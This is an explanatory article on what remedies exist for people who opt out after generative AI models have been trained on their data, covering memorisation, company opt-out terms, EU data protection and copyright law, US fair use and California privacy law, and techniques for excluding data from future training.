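# Remedies for people who opt out after an AI model has been trained on their data

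## What a late opt-out asks for, and where the data has gone

Companies that build generative AI models train them on very large collections of text, pictures and other data. They copy much of it from public websites and take some of it from their own users. Many of the people who made this material, or whom it describes, would rather not have it used. Some say so before training, but others do so only afterwards. A late opt-out is a refusal, objection or withdrawal of consent that reaches the developer after a model has been trained on the person's data.

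Late opt-outs are difficult to handle because developers can't simply reverse training. A developer can quickly delete a file, but the model trained on it is a separate object and does not change. The developer can still leave the data out of later models, retrain the existing model without it, alter the model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data (machine unlearning), or filter the model's outputs. Courts and regulators can also order the developer to delete the model, and people who opt out can be compensated.

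### From pictures to weights

A generative model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that together determine its output. The weights start out random. To train a text model, a program gives it a passage with the next word missing, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It then repeats the process with another passage. Many image generators are trained to remove noise. The program adds random noise to a captioned picture, the model estimates the noise, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the estimate. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2025), Meta says that image models "are trained by looking at billions of images and their text captions".

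Once a training step is over, the program no longer needs the picture. The step leaves tiny changes in a great many weights, added to the changes from every other picture. This is why Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tells people who ask about their personal data that models "do not store text like a database". That is accurate for an ordinary item, but there is an important exception.

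The exception is memorisation, the storing of a training item in the weights so that the model can reproduce it exactly or nearly so. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, propose a way to measure it. Take the shortest description of an item x that is possible with the help of a reference model, θ, which captures the general patterns of the language. Then take the shortest description that is possible when the trained model, θ̂, is available too. The saving, in bits, is what the trained model holds about that item in particular:

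memorisation of x = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

where H is the length of the description. A model that correctly works out 2 to the power of 100 need not have memorised the answer, since general arithmetic would produce it as well. On this measure memorisation comes in degrees, and word-for-word reproduction lies at the far end of the scale.

Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. They trained some on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so anything those models retained had to be memorised. The models could memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. With ordinary text, they memorised until they reached that capacity, then increasingly learned general patterns instead. The researchers cite a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. If the same rate holds at that size, the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes of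 detail about particular items, or roughly one part in two thousand of its training text.

Models do not memorise all training items equally. For image models, *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier work on the effects of dataset size, the number of duplicates and model capacity. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) tests dataset size alone. The researchers trained image models on different fractions of one dataset, hid 95% of a training image and had the models fill in the hidden part. Models trained on little data restored the original with high fidelity, and the share of near-copies among newly generated images rose as the dataset shrank. Removing duplicates helps. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that verbatim memorisation is much rarer in newer image models trained on deduplicated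 data. Its experiments on Stable Diffusion 2.0 still found template memorisation, in which a model keeps the layout of a training image and varies the details.

### One photographer, five places

Suppose a photographer has 300 pictures on her website, and last year a developer copied them all and trained a model on them. Hundreds of other sites have reposted one of the pictures, of a pier wrecked by a storm. The other 299 appear nowhere else. Today she writes to the developer to opt out.

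Her pictures, or links to them, are probably still in the developer's stored dataset, where the next training run could use them. They are easiest to remove from there, provided the developer can find them. The developer can use her web address to find 300 files, but not the hundreds of reposted pier pictures. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former Stability AI executive who campaigns for consent before training, argues that no existing method finds reposted copies reliably. In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024), he says that an opt-out by web address covers only sites the owner controls, that platforms such as X strip labels from inside files on upload, and that automatic recognition misses altered copies. The Hamburg data protection authority similarly warns in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that a social media user's objection does not cover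 photos of them on other people's accounts.

The model may have memorised the pier, because it was trained on so many copies. The other 299 pictures have probably left only a diffuse influence on the weights, such as a slightly better rendering of wet timber or low light, and no single weight could be identified as hers. She may not even be able to prove from the model that they were in the dataset. For language models at least, Morris and colleagues predict that most modern ones have been trained on too much data for anyone to test reliably whether an average item was included.

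She is most likely to notice the effects of training in the model's outputs. One user might ask for a storm-damaged pier and get something very close to her photograph. Another might ask for a picture in her style and no longer need to hire her. Software that compares outputs with her files could catch the near-copy, but an imitation of her style may not resemble any one of the 300 pictures.

A person's data can also influence successor models, which developers build from an earlier model or train on its outputs. Newton-Rex points out that a company could drop all of a person's files from its next dataset and still train on synthetic images generated by a model that had learned from them. He knew of no opt-out scheme that had led a company to recreate its synthetic data from scratch. A diffuse influence presumably weakens in the successor, but a memorised picture could be carried over intact.

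Finally, if the developer released an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, it cannot recall the copies other people hold. Other developers may also have collected the same pictures. Anyone with a downloaded model can continue its training on a folder of her photographs alone, in order to imitate her. The experiment on dataset size suggests that near-copies become more likely with so few images.

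### Three situations behind one letter

What she can reasonably ask for depends on how the developer came to use the pictures, and people often run three situations together.

She may be opting out after her data was used lawfully. In Europe, Meta trains on public posts under "legitimate interests", a legal basis in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that doesn't require consent but gives people a right to object. If that basis holds, Meta's training before an objection was lawful, and the person objecting is asking Meta to stop.

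Withdrawing consent is different because the person had once agreed, perhaps in a contract or through a setting she understood. She permitted the earlier use, and that permission now ends.

A court or regulator may instead find that the developer never had the right to use the pictures. That finding covers the original copying, and it need not depend on when or whether she objected.

These distinctions affect what users need to write on an objection form. Meta tells European users that an objection is not a request for deletion or a withdrawal of consent. Users who also want the information erased if their objection succeeds have to say so in the form's free-text field.

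The parties often disagree about which situation they are in, and a developer has an obvious interest in calling every late refusal a change of mind. The privacy group noyb (2025) maintains that Meta needed users' consent before it began using their posts. If noyb is right, a German user who objected in July 2025 was not late, because Meta had been using her posts unlawfully from the start. Newton-Rex makes a similar complaint about copyright, arguing that a company implicitly excuses years of earlier copying when it introduces an opt-out but leaves its existing models unchanged.

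### What companies promise

Company terms treat most late opt-outs as little more than requests to stop. LinkedIn stated on its help pages that opting out "does not affect training that has already taken place". Fortune quoted that sentence in 2024, and it was still there a year later, according to Windows Latest's *LinkedIn AI training on personal data* (2025). The company had not specified when it began training on members' data. The Windows Latest reporter, who had created his account while in the United States, found the setting already on.

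Anthropic's terms are more exact. According to *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, when a user turns training off, the company excludes both new and previously stored chats from future training runs. But the user's data "will still be included in model training that has already started", and it stays in finished models.

In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI makes a narrower promise: after an opt-out, "new conversations will not be used to train our models". This wording leaves unclear whether chats from before the opt-out may be used to train future models. Even after an opt-out, rating a single answer with a thumbs up or down can make the entire conversation available for training. The setting also doesn't delete anything from storage. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, saved chats remain until the user deletes them separately.

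PPC Land reported that Meta confirms a successful objection with an email promising not to use the person's public information for "future development and improvement" of its generative models. On 27 May 2025, the day Meta's European training was due to begin, the Hamburg authority said that an objection applies only to later training and cannot reverse training that has already happened. The authority added that current technology could not remove the data's influence from a model, a technical claim that needs testing.

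None of these settings helps the photographer, whose pictures came from her own website. For non-users, the companies mostly offer to review outputs. Under OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone, with or without an account, can ask that personal information stop appearing in ChatGPT's responses. The applicant supplies proof of identity, links to the relevant chats and detailed reasons, and OpenAI decides case by case. Anthropic likewise asks for the prompt or a screenshot, and says it has limited ability to identify one person's information in its training data. Both procedures deal with personal data such as a name or a phone number, so a photograph of a pier is unlikely to qualify.

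When OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 3, it offered image-makers a separate way to opt out. The technology news site The Decoder reported that a removal applied only to the training of the next model. Photographers had to submit each work separately with a detailed description, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025). OpenAI's planned tool, Media Manager, had still not appeared in January 2025.

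### Why refusals come late

Opt-outs come late partly because models are trained before they are released. By Newton-Rex's account, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so anyone who decided to opt out on seeing the product was already seven months late. The Copyright Alliance, which speaks for copyright owners, argues in *Why AI Opt-Out Systems Don't Work* that companies have almost always introduced opt-outs after training. Meta did give Europeans about seven weeks' notice, but the Norwegian Consumer Council protested in a letter (Forbrukerrådet, 2025) that the GDPR lets people object at any time. Meta's form kept accepting objections after the deadline, but they could no longer keep data out of training that had already taken place.

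People also have to know that they can opt out. Most website owners who do so use robots.txt, a file in which they can ask crawlers, the programs that download pages in bulk, to stay away from all or part of a site. Compliance is voluntary. Newton-Rex cites a July 2024 study by the network company Cloudflare in which 16% of the 100 most visited sites on its network blocked AI crawlers, as did 8.8% of the top 1,000 and just under 3% of the top million. When the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, 10% did so. Yet in a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% said that AI companies must ask permission first. Newton-Rex attributes the gap to people not knowing that they can opt out. On the teaching platform Udemy, for example, many instructors heard of the opt-out window only after it had closed.

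Later counts are mostly higher, though they do not measure quite the same thing. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found rules for OpenAI's training crawler on almost 21% of the top 1,000 sites in July 2025, but a rule can admit a crawler as well as block it. HasData's *The AI Crawler Block Index* (2026) found that 15% of 10,894 sites blocked at least one AI crawler in July 2026, but the sample had 1,148 news publishers added to it, and publishers block far more than other sites. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 12.7% of sites block AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% turn away all bots, so even by its count most sites do not refuse AI crawlers. The 27.2% figure is hard to reconcile with *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which found blanket bans on fewer than 2% of a large set of consistently popular sites.

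Ignorance probably doesn't explain why large sites allow AI crawlers. Liu and colleagues identified 484 popular sites that lifted their restrictions on OpenAI's crawler between August 2023 and October 2024, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with the company. A publisher may allow crawling because it has been paid to or hopes to be paid.

The case is much stronger for individuals. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt, while more than 97% wanted some mechanism to block AI crawlers. The researchers recruited through artists' professional networks, and most respondents had already taken some step against AI, so they were probably better informed than artists at large. Of the 38 artists who knew of robots.txt and had their own websites, 27 had not used it, most commonly because they did not know how. Many hosting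 services do not let artists edit the file. Squarespace offers a switch to disallow AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists' sites there had used it.

Social media users are in much the same position. In a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany commissioned by noyb, 27% had not heard of the company's training plans, only about 40% remembered seeing its notice, and 7% wanted their data used. noyb was considering a class action against Meta at the time, so the figures come from an opponent, but they fit what the artists reported.

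### Four aims

Remedies can serve four aims. Stopping further use means keeping the photographer's pictures out of later training runs, and company terms come closest to meeting this aim. Removing the data's effect means changing the weights, the outputs or the successor models so that they no longer reflect what the model learned from her pictures. Compensation pays her for a use that nobody can undo. It requires a record that her pictures were in the dataset, but it doesn't require finding them in the weights. Deterrence is aimed at the next developer, who has to decide whether getting permission before training would cost less than compensating people afterward.

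These aims can conflict. A settlement may compensate her in full while the model goes on producing pictures of piers, and an order to destroy the model may alarm the whole industry without paying her anything. How much each aim matters also depends on her situation. If the use was lawful, there is no wrong to deter, so the case for doing more than stopping further use is weaker. If it was found unlawful, a promise about future models would let the developer keep whatever it had gained. Removal matters most for the one picture that the model may have memorised. Removing the diffuse influence of the other 299 would probably change the model too little for anyone to notice, although doing the same for a hundred thousand photographers at once might change it a good deal.

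## What the law requires once data has been used

The legal force of a late opt-out depends on whether the use was lawful when it took place, whether the finished model contains the data or only the training dataset does, and whether the measure the person demands is proportionate. If the use was lawful and the model contains none of the person's data, the law rarely requires changes beyond the dataset and future training. If the use was unlawful, or the model can still reproduce the data, the person can ask for more, but a regulator or court will usually weigh the burden of the measure against the harm it would prevent.

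Data protection law and copyright law answer these questions differently, and one file can fall under both. Suppose one of the photographer's 300 pictures is a portrait of a fisherman, with his name in the caption. She owns the copyright, and he has rights over the picture because it is personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person. A picture of an empty pier also has a copyright owner, but it contains little information about any person.

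### Consent, objection and erasure in the EU

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, including storing it. AI developers mostly rely on consent or legitimate interests, and how a person opts out depends on which of the two the developer relies on.

A person who consented can withdraw at any time under Article 7(3), but withdrawal is not retroactive. If the fisherman agreed to training in March and withdraws in October, the training run in June remains lawful. From October, the developer needs another legal basis to keep his portrait in its dataset. It should also need one to keep the model's weights if they contain his data, because storing them is also a use.

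If the developer relied on legitimate interests, the fisherman can object under Article 21 of the GDPR, but he must give grounds relating to his particular situation. An early version of the French data protection authority's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (CNIL, 2024) gave as examples compromising photographs and things a person wrote online as a minor. The developer must then stop processing his data unless it can demonstrate compelling legitimate grounds that override his. The right to object is unconditional only for direct marketing.

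The right to erasure under Article 17 largely follows from the other rights. It applies when a person withdraws consent and the developer has no other legal basis, when an objection succeeds, or when the use was unlawful from the start. Exceptions include freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. Someone who can show that the use was unlawful is in a better position than someone who objects to a lawful use, because only the objector has to explain what is special about their situation.

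None of these articles mentions AI models, but they clearly cover the portrait in the developer's dataset. Whether they also cover the weights depends on whether the weights hold personal data.

### When a model holds personal data

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, whether a trained model can count as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered that authorities have to decide case by case. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, in a different form from the original but still recoverable. Some developers would have preferred the board to treat trained models as always anonymous, since the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information.

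For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that somebody could obtain such data, on purpose or by accident, by querying it. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it has to be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a single person's memorised details could bring the model under the GDPR. The developer must document its claim of anonymity, and passing a test against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. A model open to the public has to withstand more than one that only employees can use. Some models cannot count as anonymous because of their purpose, such as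 one tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their voice.

Many large language models probably fail too. In its current guidance, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), the CNIL considers that language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures. But a model that holds a prime minister's biography may hold nothing about the fisherman, so he still has to show that his own data is connected to the weights.

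### Orders after unlawful training

If an authority finds that training was unlawful, it can fine the developer, temporarily restrict use of the data, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. Where partial erasure is impossible, the EDPB says authorities may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. They may consider the risks to people, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider whether the developer could correct the infringement another way, such as by retraining.

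Unlawful training does not automatically make later use of the model unlawful. If the developer that trained the model also runs it, and the model still contains personal data, the authority has to assess the particular case. If the developer relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the unlawful training counts against the developer in the balancing of interests. If another company runs the model, the authority should ask whether that company properly checked where the data came from. The company would find it hard to claim it did not know the training was unlawful if a regulator or court had already ruled against the training.

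The board is more lenient when the developer trains unlawfully and then makes the model anonymous. The GDPR would no longer apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach would not affect it. This makes some sense because a model without personal data no longer threatens anyone's privacy, but a developer could train unlawfully, make the model anonymous later, and keep both the model and most of its commercial value. The authority could still fine the developer for the training. National law may also be stricter. The board notes in its opinion that Italy's data protection code prohibits the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

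### How the CNIL weighs a request

The CNIL's guidance sets out a procedure for applying these principles to individual requests. It is a regulator's interpretation, and a court could disagree. People can exercise their rights over the training dataset, and over the model if it is not anonymous. The CNIL recommends that developers tell applicants whether they understand a request to concern the dataset or the model, especially when changing the dataset will not change the existing model.

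The developer then has to find the person's data in the model. Some models clearly contain it, because the developer built them to output personal data from training. With most others, the developer may be able to demonstrate that it cannot identify individuals in the weights. Article 11 of the GDPR then relieves it of much of the duty to act, but it must tell the person so if possible and let them supply more information. If the developer still has the training data, it can search there for the person and test whether the model reproduces what it finds. If it no longer has the training data, it can at least work out what kinds of data the model is likely to have memorised.

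For generative models, the CNIL recommends an internal procedure for testing the model with a list of carefully chosen prompts. The developer may also ask the applicant which prompts he thinks make the model reproduce his data. The fisherman could send in his portrait and its caption, and the developer's staff could check whether the caption produces a close match to the portrait. Text is harder to interpret. A chatbot that correctly states his profession may have memorised a page about him, guessed from general patterns, or found the page through a live web search. In the last case, the data is in a connected source, not in the model, and he may have to write to whoever controls that source.

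Tests for memorisation sometimes find nothing but cannot rule it out. In that case, the CNIL recommends telling the person that the model may have memorised their data. This notice is candid, but the person can hardly enforce a right to erasure when nobody has located the data.

If the developer does find his data, it has to weigh his interests against its own freedom to conduct a business. On his side, it considers how sensitive the data is, the risk that disclosure would pose to him, and any false statements the model makes about him, such as that he is a criminal or dead. On its own side, it considers how feasible and burdensome the remedy would be. The CNIL counts computing, environmental, human and financial burdens, above all those of retraining.

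It gives two examples. In the first, a large language model draws on many public sources and correctly tells users what roles certain public figures hold. One of these figures asks the developer to erase her from the model. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive. In the second, a model that helps insurance companies was trained on real claims. A claimant who had not objected to being in the training data finds that certain questions make the model reveal the financial settlement of his case. The developer must in principle propose a solution.

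Besides the difference in cost, the public figure objects to accurate information about a public role, while the claimant objects to the disclosure of private financial details. The claimant's opt-out is also late, but the CNIL doesn't hold the delay against him. He has a right to some remedy, though not necessarily to retraining. The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy and lets developers answer many requests with one periodic run. Where retraining would be disproportionate, it recommends measures such as an output filter, as long as the developer can show that the filter is effective and users can't get around it.

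The CNIL's guidance has become more lenient toward developers since the July 2024 version. That version told them to consider retraining whenever it was not disproportionate, which would depend mainly on the sensitivity of the data and the risks of disclosure. The current version gives the cost of retraining equal prominence. The earlier version also required developers who copied data from the web to keep the address of every page. The current version drops that requirement and adds that a developer unable to identify people need not keep its training data just so it can retrain.

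Some of this can be defended on privacy grounds, because developers that had to keep everyone's name and face to answer a few requests would be storing more personal data about everyone. That argument is much weaker for web addresses, which reveal far less and may be the only practical way to find one person's files. Under the cost test, the more a developer has spent on training a model, the stronger its case for leaving the model as it is. But the CNIL says developers may later have to grant requests they can refuse today, if techniques for identifying and removing data improve.

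### The EU's proposal on objecting to AI training

The right to object may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A proposed Article 88c would clarify when developers can rely on legitimate interests for AI. The proposed safeguards included an unconditional right to object, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note* (2026).

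An unconditional right to object would have helped people who opt out late. They would not have had to give reasons, and the developer could not have refused by citing compelling grounds of its own. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor pointed out that such a right goes beyond Article 21 and recommended adding it to that article, as reported in PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*.

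Member states, which negotiate in the Council, opposed Article 88c outright in their draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October they agreed on a position that revives the idea as Article 88bis. The new article would allow companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, and it refers to the existing right to object instead of an unconditional one.

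noyb calls the result a "digital expropriation of Europeans". It argues that the new article would make AI uses automatically lawful and that the reference to Article 21 adds nothing, because Article 21 would apply anyway. The German news site KIberblick gives a milder reading in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). There, companies would still have to balance their interests against those of the people concerned, and the right to object would apply to AI processing whatever its legal basis. If that reading is correct, the reference does add something, since Article 21 currently doesn't cover processing based on consent or a contract. It would still be a conditional right.

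The Council's text also covers sensitive data, such as health information, that incidentally ends up in a training set. A company that finds such data would have to delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The GDPR would then expressly accept blocking instead of erasure for this category of data.

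None of this is law yet. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The institutions will then negotiate. For now, the current Article 21 applies to people who object after their data has been used.

### Copyright reservations made after training

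The photographer's position is different because EU copyright law lets her refuse in advance but has no equivalent of withdrawing consent for people who never gave it. Copying a protected work normally requires permission, but Article 4 of Directive 2019/790 makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns and other information. The exception applies if the developer has lawful access to the work and the owner has not expressly reserved the right to mine it. For material online, an appropriate reservation is one that machines can read, such as an instruction in a file or in the page's metadata. Lawyers dispute how far the exception covers training generative models. But the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations, which suggests that its drafters thought the exception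 relevant.

The directive doesn't expressly deal with a reservation made after training. The natural reading is that the condition has to be met when the developer makes the copy. If the photographer had no reservation on her site last year, adding one today would not make last year's copying unlawful.

The photographer's reservation should still affect what the developer does next. Downloading her pictures again would create new copies, which would now require her permission. Copies already in the dataset are a harder case. The directive lets a developer keep them for as long as text and data mining requires, and a developer could argue that this covers further training runs from the same stored files. The photographer could reply that each run makes new copies in a computer's memory, so her reservation applies to every new run. Her argument fits the purpose of the reservation better, because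 otherwise a developer could collect everything once and ignore all later refusals.

It is therefore often more useful to ask whether she had already refused. If her site had a valid reservation when the crawler arrived, the copying fell outside Article 4, and this month's letter is a complaint about an earlier breach. She may have trouble proving it. The reposted copies of the pier picture are another difficulty, because most of the sites that carry it probably had no reservation.

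### Whether the weights are a copy

The discussion so far concerns copies that developers make while building a model. If the weights themselves contain a copy of her picture, timing matters much less, because the developer would be storing a copy today and would make another whenever it duplicated the model onto a new server. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, note that courts paid little attention to this possibility until November 2025. That month, a German court and an English court reached opposite results within a week of each other.

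The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich after simple prompts led ChatGPT to output the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The regional court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this amounted to reproduction under copyright law, even though the text existed only as values spread across the weights. It also held that the exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because the exception permits copying for analysis and a stored copy of a lyric goes beyond that. On this view, a copyright owner can act against memorisation even if she reserved her rights only after training, or never reserved them.

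In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court accepted that such a copy could be intangible, but rejected the claim because it found that the model's weights did not store Getty's pictures and never had.

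The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA's case concerned lyrics that the model could reproduce. Getty's case did not rely on particular photographs being stored in the weights, and the court considered the model as a product of training on a vast collection. A model could well contain the photographer's much-copied picture of a pier and none of her other pictures. Both rulings are first-instance decisions, so higher courts may disagree. The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025.

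The underlying disagreement is about what counts as storing a work. One side points out that a compressed file is still a copy, even though a person can't read it, because a machine can turn it back into the work. On this view, if a short prompt produces a lyric, the model must have contained that information. The other side answers that weights record statistical relationships and that a model's output usually depends on probability. A user might get a lyric once in ten attempts, or only after typing in half of it. It is hard to say how much of the lyric must come from the user before the model no longer counts as storing it.

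Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, expect courts to take a functional approach, finding a copy of a work in a model only if people can get the model to output that work without much difficulty. They consider this the most likely result under current US law but unsatisfying as policy. The article discloses that Lemley has previously represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases. Their prediction fits both European outcomes reasonably well, though neither court put the test in those words.

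Under a test based on ease of extraction, a model's legal status could change when somebody discovers a better way of prompting it, even though its weights stay the same. It is also unclear whether the test would apply to the model alone or to the product with its output filter. If the filter counts, a model could cease to be a stored copy in law once the developer adds a filter, without any change to the weights. That would not work for an open-weight model, which people can run without the filter.

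Under the EDPB's test, a model falls under the GDPR unless the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. The copyright test Lemley and Cooper expect has a much higher threshold, since a model would contain a copy of a work only if extraction is straightforward. Suppose an expert might recover the fisherman's portrait from a model after several days of effort. The model could then hold his personal data without holding a copy of the photographer's picture, and he could ask for erasure from the weights when she could not.

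### Fair use in the United States

US copyright law gives people no general right to opt out of AI training, either before or after it happens. Whether the training was lawful depends on whether the copying was fair use, a defence for which courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. If training on the photographer's pictures was fair use, the developer did not need her permission; otherwise, it infringed her copyright. An objection from her, even before training, would not have changed either result.

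Courts have not settled whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is infringement or fair use. According to Lemley and Cooper, more than a hundred pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright. In June 2025, two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use, in separate cases against Anthropic and Meta. The judge in the Meta case ruled narrowly, stressing that the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, so other authors with better evidence might win. The judge in the Anthropic case did not excuse the company's collection of pirated books, and Anthropic later settled with authors over it.

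In contrast, courts rejected the fair use defence of ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, to train a competing legal search tool. A federal court in Delaware ruled against ROSS in 2025, primarily because it was developing a substitute for Westlaw. On 29 September 2026, the appeals court for the Third Circuit also ruled that the use was not fair. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026), the court distinguished the search tool from generative AI, and so left open whether training generative AI is fair use. The ruling doesn't bind courts in California, where many of the cases against AI companies are pending.

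The ROSS decision is most useful to people whose work was used to train a direct competitor's product. The photographer could argue that an image generator competes with her for commissions, but ROSS built its product to replace a specific existing one. Her pictures are a tiny part of a general-purpose generator's training data, and it would be difficult to trace a lost commission to them.

US courts have also rejected the argument that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. They have not yet decided whether a model that has memorised a particular work contains a copy of it. Even if they decide that it does, the copyright owner would have to meet a separate test for an injunction before a court would order changes to the model.

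### Personal information in models under California law

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that misuse personal data, sometimes by having them delete models, but individuals can't bring such cases themselves. California comes closest to answering the question that the Irish authority put to the EDPB. Its consumer privacy act gives residents rights to access, correct and delete personal information that larger businesses hold about them. An amendment, AB 1008, in force since January 2025, makes clear that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it.

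A developer in California therefore can't reject a request simply because a model contains only numbers. Like the EDPB's test, AB 1008 depends on whether personal information can come out of the model. But the law doesn't specify how likely that has to be or how to delete something from a model. It changes the definition of personal information and leaves the existing limits on people's rights in place.

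Those limits exclude many late opt-outs. The right to delete covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and the act generally exempts publicly available information. A Californian whose name and portrait a developer copied from someone else's public website would probably gain little. The law is more promising for someone who typed details of an illness into a chatbot and later learned that the company had trained on the conversation, because the company collected that information directly from her and it was never public. If a model can output the information, she has a good argument that her right to delete extends to the model. She would still have to show that the model can output it, and the company would need a way to remove it.

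## Excluding the data from the next model, and retraining the current one

The cheapest response to a late opt-out is prospective exclusion, in which the developer leaves the person's data out of every future training run but doesn't change existing models. Retraining goes further: the developer trains the current model again from the start without the contested data and replaces the old weights with the new ones. For both remedies, the developer must first find the person's data in the dataset.

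### How exclusion works

The developer first finds the stored items that the request covers. For a chatbot user, it can look up the conversations saved under her account. For the photographer, it can search the dataset for her web address, and it could compare her files with the stored pictures to find copies from other sites.

The developer then deletes the matching items, including those in cleaned or filtered versions of the dataset. Developers also keep smaller datasets for fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose), and they train on users' ratings and corrections. Kota writes in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* (2026), an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that privacy teams exclude the person's data from all of these.

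After deleting the files, the developer adds their source to an exclusion list and applies the list to each new batch of data, because a crawler could download the files again. To recognise them, the developer has to keep some identifying information, such as the person's web address or a short fingerprint computed from each file. Before the next training run starts, the developer checks the assembled dataset against the list and ideally keeps a record so that an auditor can repeat the check.

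Swiss researchers did something similar on a very large scale for Apertus, a family of language models they released in September 2025. Web datasets combine crawls from many years, and the people who compile them usually apply robots.txt, if at all, only as it stood on the day of each crawl. A newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2023 may therefore still have its 2015 articles in the dataset. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes how the team applied newer refusals to older crawls. They took the million English and the million non-English web domains that contributed the most text, and fetched the January 2025 robots.txt file of each one they could still reach. If a site blocked any of about a dozen AI crawlers, even just OpenAI's, they removed its text from every crawl back to 2013.

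The filter shrank the main English dataset by about 8%, from 4.9 trillion to 4.5 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). It shrank the multilingual dataset by about 4%, from 47 trillion to 45 trillion tokens.

The team did all this before training. Apertus is good evidence that a developer can honour a refusal made years after the crawl, but it doesn't provide a way to change a model that has already been trained. A site that added its block in February 2025 was too late, even though the models did not become available until seven months later.

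An earlier scheme handled opt-outs by releasing new versions of a dataset. The Stack is a collection of source code from GitHub, published in 2022 by the research project BigCode. The code has permissive licences, which let almost anyone reuse it, but BigCode still let programmers opt out and left their files out of later versions. This did not change models already trained on earlier versions. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used training data derived from version 1.2, which omits the files of people who had opted out by then. A programmer who opted out after that would have had to wait for another version and hope that model developers switched to it.

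### Where exclusion fails

Excluding pages by web address misses copies on other sites. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measured how many remain by applying the same kind of filter to FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and looking for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with articles from the *New York Times* website. Removing the newspaper's own site lowered the share of matching documents from 0.354% to 0.267%, a drop of only about a quarter.

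Many of the remaining matches were *Times* articles that other people had republished on sites without a block. But not every match is a copy that someone should have removed. The health news site Medical Xpress blocks AI crawlers, but it republishes university announcements that also appear elsewhere without restriction. Matches with the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange included lines from Poe's "The Raven".

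Exclusion therefore works well for the 299 pictures that appear only on the photographer's own site, but badly for her picture of the pier, which has been widely reposted and is the one the next model is most likely to memorise.

Developers of language models can reduce that risk without finding the copies. The Apertus team used a method called Goldfish loss, which skips about one token in fifty when scoring the model's predictions, so the model isn't trained to produce those tokens. A formula applied to the preceding text determines which tokens are skipped, so identical copies of a passage have the same gaps and the model can't learn from one copy what it missed in another. In the team's tests, this largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages that had appeared 128 times in the training data. An altered copy may have different gaps, which weakens the protection. The method also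 doesn't help a person who objects to any use of her text in training, since the model still learns from it.

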